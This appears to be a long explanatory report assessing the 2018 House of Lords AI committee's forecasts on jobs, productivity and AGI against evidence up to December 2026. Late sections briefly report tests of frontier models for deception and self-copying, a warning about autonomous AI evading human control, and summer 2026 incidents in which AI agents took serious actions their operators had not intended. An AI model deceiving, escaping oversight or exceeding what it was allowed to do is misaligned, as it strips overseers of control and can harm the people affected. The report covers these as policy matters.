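AI's effect is even harder to find across the whole labour market. Early in 2024, the Lords inquiry into large language models reported seeing no plausible evidence of imminent mass unemployment from AI, according to Building's *Lords report downplays new tech's potential to disrupt labour market*. Two years later, Bloomberg Economics analysed British job vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI. Vacancies were falling before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, fell further just after, and have risen since the summer of 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Wrongly Blamed for Britain's Job Losses, Analysis Suggests* (2026). Tax records also showed more private-sector employees in several vulnerable sectors than before ChatGPT.

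The earlier fall is hard to attribute to AI because it began before employers had the technology. The recovery since 2024 is weaker evidence against an AI effect, since other things affect vacancies too, and exposed occupations might have recovered faster without AI. Totals like these can also hide a shift from junior to senior staff.

AI now writes a great deal of code, so software is an obvious place to look for its effect on jobs. Britain had 492,000 full-time programmers and software developers according to FE News' *Study reveals the UK's most popular jobs in 2026* (2026), compared with 487,000 in the year to December 2024 according to theHRDirector's *Revealed*. Their share of all full-time employees stayed at about 2.2%. The software company Ciphr, which publishes these rankings, takes its numbers from the Annual Population Survey, a household survey, so a difference of 5,000 could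 easily be due to chance. A collapse in programming work looks unlikely from these figures, but they cover programmers of every age and cannot show whether companies have stopped hiring beginners.

In a survey published in November 2025 by the CIPD, the professional body for human resources, 17% of employers said they expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, as quoted in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Employment* (2025). That figure measures intentions and does not show how many jobs each employer expected to cut. The number of employees on company payrolls fell by 85,000, or 0.3%, in the year to May 2026, according to Stafforce's *ONS Labour Market Overview July 2026* (2026), but a fall that small has many possible causes.

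The fall in retail jobs has rival explanations. Britain had an average of 2.81 million retail jobs in 2025, which Retail Insight Network reports was 383,000 (12%) fewer than in 2015. The decline is consistent with PwC's forecast, which put 44% of jobs in wholesale and retail at high risk by the 2030s. But the head of the British Retail Consortium, the industry's trade body, blamed "the high costs of employment" and warned of a "jobless generation" in City AM's *UK risks 'jobless generation' as retail hiring plummets* (2026). A trade body has an interest in blaming costs that the government can lower. Online shopping has also reduced work in shops for years, and AI has played little part in that.

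For young people, the better-documented change so far is in how employers recruit. In the House of Lords in February 2026, one member complained that software now writes so many job applications that a vacancy can attract tens of thousands more than it should. Employers use software to handle the volume. According to a question in the House of Lords' *Employment*, the interim report of a review led by the former minister Alan Milburn found that algorithms screen a growing share of entry-level applications before a person sees them. AI can therefore make a first job harder to get even where the number of such jobs has not changed.

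In June 2026 the employment minister, Kate Dearden, summarised the government's view in the Department for Business and Trade's *Artificial Intelligence and Automation* (2026), saying there was "limited conclusive evidence AI is reducing employment". This fairly describes the British data. It is consistent with the committee's forecast, which allowed decades, but counts against the witnesses who expected many blue-collar and white-collar jobs to go within a very short time.

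About 70% of the British workforce have jobs that are "exposed" to AI, according to CPA UK's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), more than Frey and Osborne's figure for the United States. But a job can be exposed because AI helps the person doing it. The government's own method separates exposure from "complementarity", the degree to which AI and the worker make each other more useful.

Ministers have gone back to training as the answer. They aim to teach AI skills to 10 million workers and said in July 2026 that they had reached 1.7 million, several hundred times as many people as used Get Help to Retrain. That figure does not measure how much each person learned. A witness also told a House of Commons committee that companies may hire people who already have the right skills instead of retraining their own staff. The witness said that digital technology had turned some bank staff into relationship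 managers, but that these were not necessarily the people who had been tellers.

### Productivity and the Solow paradox

The committee's report was more cautious about productivity than its press notice. The notice, UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords committee*, said that AI "could deliver a major boost to the economy for years to come". In the report, the committee shared its witnesses' optimism but recalled the economist Robert Solow's remark that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

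Solow was describing the 1970s and 1980s, when businesses bought many computers but hardly any benefit seemed to show up in measured productivity, especially in the United States. Some economists concluded that computers had done little for productivity. Others thought the gains were delayed, and pointed to the faster growth of the 1990s. The committee did not choose between these views, and inferred only that AI's effect was unlikely to be straightforward. The paradox makes it hard to judge AI early, because a technology that will raise productivity in ten years looks the same at first as one that never will.

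The committee also feared that small companies would miss out. Businesses with fewer than ten staff accounted for a third of employment, and many had not adopted existing digital tools. The software company Sage told the inquiry that companies spent an average of 120 working days a year on administration, about 5% of the manpower of an average small or medium-sized business. The committee wanted the AI Council to find out what was holding such companies back.

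The report set these hopes against "almost non-existent" productivity growth since the 2008 financial crisis. Official figures at the time supported that description, but they were too low. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) had relied on people's own reports of their hours, which increasingly overstated how long they worked and so understated what they produced per hour. A new method raises the estimate of average growth between 2009 and 2019 from 0.7% to 1.3% a year (Taylor, 2026, *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*). Growth did slow after the crisis, but Britain was doing better in 2018 than the committee could have known.

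On the new method, output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.5% higher than a year earlier and output per worker was 2.0% higher (ONS, 2026), a good year by recent British standards. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) calculate in *Q3 2026* that output per hour has risen 8.8% since 2019. That is about 1.2% a year, no faster than in the disappointing decade before, although the period since 2019 includes the pandemic.

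McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles also report that output has grown by 7.9% since 2019 while hours worked have fallen by 0.9%. Successful automation would produce this pattern, but so would labour costs high enough to discourage hiring. Before the ONS adopted its new method, the Productivity Institute's *The boom in the denominator* argued that a gain which appears because labour input has stopped growing "is not an improvement in capability". The national figures alone cannot show how much of the recent growth, if any, came from AI.

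If AI were behind it, businesses would probably be adopting the technology quickly, and the British evidence for that is mixed. Job adverts asking for AI skills rose by about 68,000 in 2025, but only back to roughly their 2022 level, according to PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026). The CBI, which represents employers, reports that many businesses see AI's potential but struggle to prepare their organisations and staff for it.

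Small companies seem to be improving more slowly, as the committee feared. The accounting software company Xero found that small companies' median sales per hour worked rose by 1.2% after inflation in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK small business productivity loses momentum* (2026). This is less than half the growth the ONS recorded for the whole economy. But sales are not the same as output, and Xero found large differences between industries, with retail doing badly, so much of the gap may be unrelated to AI use.

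## Artificial general intelligence and the limits of deep learning, 2018 to 2026

Lord Giddens, a sociologist on the committee, told three professors at its first public hearing, on 10 October 2017, that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) mattered for how far AI would "intrude into job markets". Six months later the committee concluded that there had been almost no progress towards AGI. That judgement has aged badly, although most AI researchers at the time would have agreed that AGI was a long way off.

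### What the committee wrote about AGI

In paragraph 16 of the 2018 report, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote that there had been "little to no progress" in developing AGI. Its summary called many of the hopes and fears about AI "out of kilter with reality". The committee discussed superintelligent machines and a world without work, but thought the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It probably meant that people were overstating the near-term prospect of superintelligence, though it gave no date and did not say that AGI was impossible.

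Paragraph 43 contains a stronger statement, that superintelligence was a remote threat and a distraction from immediate problems, but the committee was reporting its witnesses' views. Many of them were AI researchers or had links to AI companies, and they blamed Hollywood and the press for frightening people. They had an interest in calming the public because they feared the kind of hostility that genetically modified crops had met in the 1990s. Evidence from Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times supported their complaint about the press. She told the committee that an article with robots or AI in the headline was guaranteed twice as many clicks.

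Elon Musk had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to SCL's *AI*, a technology law society's article about the report. Within days of the report's publication, a commentator objected in The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) that the committee had left out the danger from superintelligent machines.

The judgement in paragraph 16 rested on Michael Wooldridge's written evidence alone, and Viscount Ridley, a committee member, asked him about it at the October hearing. According to UK Parliament's *ai oral evidence volume*, Wooldridge replied that general AI was "the dream of conscious machines" and might be possible but was not in sight. But under the committee's own definition, a convincing simulation of human abilities would count as AGI, and a machine need not be conscious to produce one. So the committee used a judgement about conscious machines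 to support a claim about something that might be much easier to build.

The committee had also heard a less dismissive view from Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had made the subject famous. Testifying alongside Wooldridge, he agreed that AI systems had very little common sense or grasp of language, but called it an open question how much that would change in ten years. When Giddens doubted that a machine could ever master meaning without living in the real world, Bostrom answered that newer systems learned what an apple was from pictures of apples, whereas older ones had only manipulated a symbol for it. He thought it might not be too early to set out a vision of advanced AI that would benefit all of humanity, though he was not asking for a law the following year.

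The committee left DeepMind's ambition to build a general-purpose learning machine, which members had heard about a month earlier, to an appendix.

### The judgement by the standards of 2018

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They reported the 352 replies in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which appeared two months before the committee called for evidence. Taken together, the researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. Their forecasts varied widely, and researchers from Asia expected it about 44 years sooner than those from North America.

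By this standard the committee's view was ordinary. But a 10% chance within nine years is high for something that could change every part of the economy, and governments prepare for less likely events. The committee could have accepted Wooldridge's view and still asked someone to watch for signs that it was wrong. None of the tasks it listed for the AI Council, the Office for AI, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the Alan Turing Institute involved tracking progress towards more general systems.

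One witness was also too little evidence for such an important claim. At the same hearing Wooldridge said that driverless car technology was "solved" and that the cars could plausibly be on British motorways within five years. Five years later there were none, so his forecast for this narrow task was too optimistic. He also underestimated progress on general tasks.

### The expected limits of deep learning

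The committee had technical reasons for its caution. Deep learning needed large, expensive datasets and a great deal of computing power. Computing had become cheap because manufacturers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but this pattern, known as Moore's law, seemed to be slowing down.

Systems were also poor at "transfer learning", or applying what they had learned from one task to another. DeepMind had adapted its Go-playing program to chess, but transfer mostly remained difficult. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics thought that deep learning might plateau once researchers had picked "all the low hanging fruit". Even Geoffrey Hinton had warned that the deep-learning revolution might be ending. Other witnesses were more hopeful and pointed to chips designed for AI, such as Google's.

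The committee concluded that the focus on deep learning might be distracting people from other approaches that could produce the next big advances, and asked the government and universities to support a wider range of research. It based its argument partly on the history of neural networks, which Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, had once dismissed as "sterile" and which Hinton revived when most of the field was working on something else. The committee was also impressed by Prowler.io, a Cambridge start-up that combined several methods so that its software could make decisions from less data.

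The advice to fund a range of approaches was sensible, especially since companies were already paying for deep learning. But earlier shifts in AI research were no reason to expect the fashion for deep learning to end soon.

### How general-purpose models got past them

The design behind today's general-purpose models already existed when the committee began work. In June 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network that relates each word in a passage to the others and runs efficiently on many chips at once. OpenAI released its first GPT model, a transformer trained on text, two months after the committee's report.

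In the first stage of training such a model, the network is given part of a text and predicts the next word, and the training program adjusts the network's connections to make the right word more likely. The text itself contains the answer, so nobody has to label the data by hand. Over billions of repetitions the network learns grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because all of these improve its predictions. A witness told a later UK parliamentary inquiry that the data amounted to "the whole of the internet", which is a slight exaggeration.

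In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the error in these guesses falls predictably as models grow. If *C* is the computing power used in training, and developers use it efficiently, the error is roughly proportional to *C* to the power of −0.05. Ten times as much computing therefore reduces the error by only about 11%, but a company could now estimate how much better a larger model would predict text before paying for it. GPT-3, released that year, had about 1,500 times as many adjustable connections as the first GPT. It could translate, do simple arithmetic and write short programs after seeing a few examples in the user's request, with no further training.

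Deep learning did need enormous amounts of data and computing power, as the witnesses said, but this did not soon stop its progress, as they had expected. Companies bought far more chips, and specialised chips helped, as the optimists had predicted. Transfer between tasks, supposedly a weakness, became the main reason to use these models. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues had expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT was doing so by the end of 2022. In 2023 Hinton said he no longer thought that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further.

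The committee's advice to support other approaches looks better than the forecast of a plateau. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and is rewarded for success. They also connect models to software that checks mathematical proofs by logical rules. Both ideas are older than the deep-learning boom, but they have succeeded in combination with very large neural networks, whereas Prowler.io had hoped to manage with less data.

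The committee predicted that the excitement of 2018 would not last indefinitely. There had been no third AI winter by December 2026, but the prediction had no deadline and could still come true. The committee's more specific expectation, that investment would persist because companies were already selling AI products, was correct.

### The "day in the life"

The report's opening story, about a politician and a disputed video, fared better. In October 2025 the Conservative MP George Freeman was in much the same position. He reported to the police a fake video in which he appeared to announce that he was defecting to Reform UK.

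The story's main character also receives an email, apparently from his or her partner, that convincingly imitates the partner's style and asks for bank login details. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues tested how well AI could write such messages by emailing 101 people who had agreed to take part in a study. About 54% of those sent emails that AI had researched and written without help clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts. Only 12% clicked in a comparison group that received ordinary junk messages.

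The story's software bank agent, Sarah, was also close to reality. Three weeks after the committee published its report, Google demonstrated a system that could telephone a hair salon and book an appointment in a human-sounding voice. The customer in the story does not much mind being fooled, although one of the committee's own principles was that AI should not have autonomous power to deceive people. The car that senses its driver's agitation and chooses relaxing music has been slower to arrive.

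The committee chose these examples well, but they were close to what already existed. Its footnotes cite face-swapping software, a company that imitated voices and a recent expert report on the malicious use of AI. The committee also imagined a separate product for each job, whereas a single general-purpose model can now write the fake email, summarise the office's legal documents, tutor the daughter for her exam and speak as Sarah.

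### From a London summit to Bletchley Park

The committee wanted a summit in London by the end of 2019 that would bring together countries, companies, academics and civil society "on as equal a footing as possible" to agree on a framework for ethical AI. Ministers eventually hosted a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. It was about frontier AI, mainly the misuse of the most capable models, for example to make weapons, and the possibility of people losing control of them.

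These risks were much closer to the fears that the committee had called out of kilter with reality than to its own agenda. More than 100 organisations and campaigners, including the Open Rights Group, which had given evidence to the committee in 2017, complained in an open letter that large technology companies dominated the event. But 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union on the need to cooperate on these risks. This was a small step towards the committee's hope that Britain could steer other countries away from an AI arms race.

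The government also launched the AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, at the summit. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious threats such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and not on bias, which had been one of the committee's main worries in 2018.

### Superintelligence in Parliament, 2024 to 2026

The Lords first tried to return policy to more immediate problems. Witnesses had told the Communications and Digital Committee that deepfakes and facial recognition were more pressing, according to Computer Weekly's *Experts call for government to look beyond AI safety*. In its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*, the committee criticised the government for focusing too narrowly on the safety of advanced models. The committee thought it almost certain that no threat to human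 existence would materialise within three years, and highly likely that none would within ten. This resembles the 2018 report's view, with time frames added.

Two years later some peers were far more worried. In a debate on 8 January 2026, the Conservative Lord Fairfax called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control.

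On 3 February Baroness Berger asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive. Lord Leong, answering for the government, said some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Ranger, a Conservative, replied that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". Leong said the AI Security Institute had run more than 30 tests of frontier models in the previous couple of months, looking for dangers such as deception and the ability to copy themselves. Ministers had not adopted their own date, but they now treated superintelligence as something to prepare for.

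By the autumn the government had measurements as well as forecasts. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told MPs that the AI Security Institute had measured the length of the hacking and cyber-defence tasks that the best models could finish dependably. That length had doubled every five months since late 2024, or grown about fivefold a year, and the newest models were improving even faster. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Institute also reported incidents over the summer in which AI agents had taken serious actions that their operators had not intended. The committee had heard about this kind of problem in Cambridge in 2017, when Sarah Dillon, who studied stories about AI, told members that she was more concerned about systems that were incompetent or whose values did not match society's than about malevolent machines.

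In September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill banning the development of superintelligence in Britain. The government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). When Lord Goldsmith, one of the signatories, asked about international rules, ministers cited the institute's work with its foreign counterparts and a British-chaired network for measuring advanced AI (UK Parliament, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Breese found that ministers were still struggling to agree which risks their rules should address.

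### AGI and ordinary risks in December 2026

Progress towards AGI can no longer be described as "little to none". In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science about how hard certain logic problems are to solve. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the company's model found the core method with no human input.

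Models have also improved at unfamiliar tasks, which witnesses stressed as a weakness in 2017. ARC-AGI-3 tests systems in new game-like environments without instructions. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to the test's organisers, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

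Yet these systems do not have the full range of human abilities that the committee's definition requires. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to the company's announcement of the model. The best agent a year earlier scored 2.5%. Despite this improvement, the model still falls short on more than half of the projects.

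The committee's two categories do not fit such a system well. Lord Tarassenko described a better scale, from Google DeepMind, in a January Lords debate published in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026). The scale has five levels, from the ability of an unskilled person to that of a machine that outperforms everyone, and treats narrow and general systems separately.

The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, who had shown committee members round DeepMind in 2017, expected AGI within two to three years (*'It's Soon'*). By AGI he means a system with all human cognitive abilities, which is close to the committee's definition. He has an interest in the forecast because he runs a company that is trying to build AGI, and it may well arrive later than he expects. But the forecast is a serious one, and the committee thought him worth consulting.

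The committee's other claim, that ordinary risks matter most, does not depend on AGI being far away. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan defended a stronger version of it in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as proofs, and open-ended tasks. On this view, governments should put less effort into predicting superintelligence and more into making society resilient, which would help against fraud and cyberattacks whether or not AGI arrives.

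This is a good argument for dealing with ordinary risks first, but a weaker one for ignoring the others. Slow adoption by hospitals and offices does little to protect against an agent that misbehaves inside the company developing it, and some of the incidents of summer 2026 happened at AI developers. The two kinds of risk also overlap, since a model that can break into computers by itself is useful to criminals and also harder to contain.

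On 30 November Burnham read a committee of MPs part of a letter that the AI Security Institute had just sent him. The institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development" (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). It said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement.
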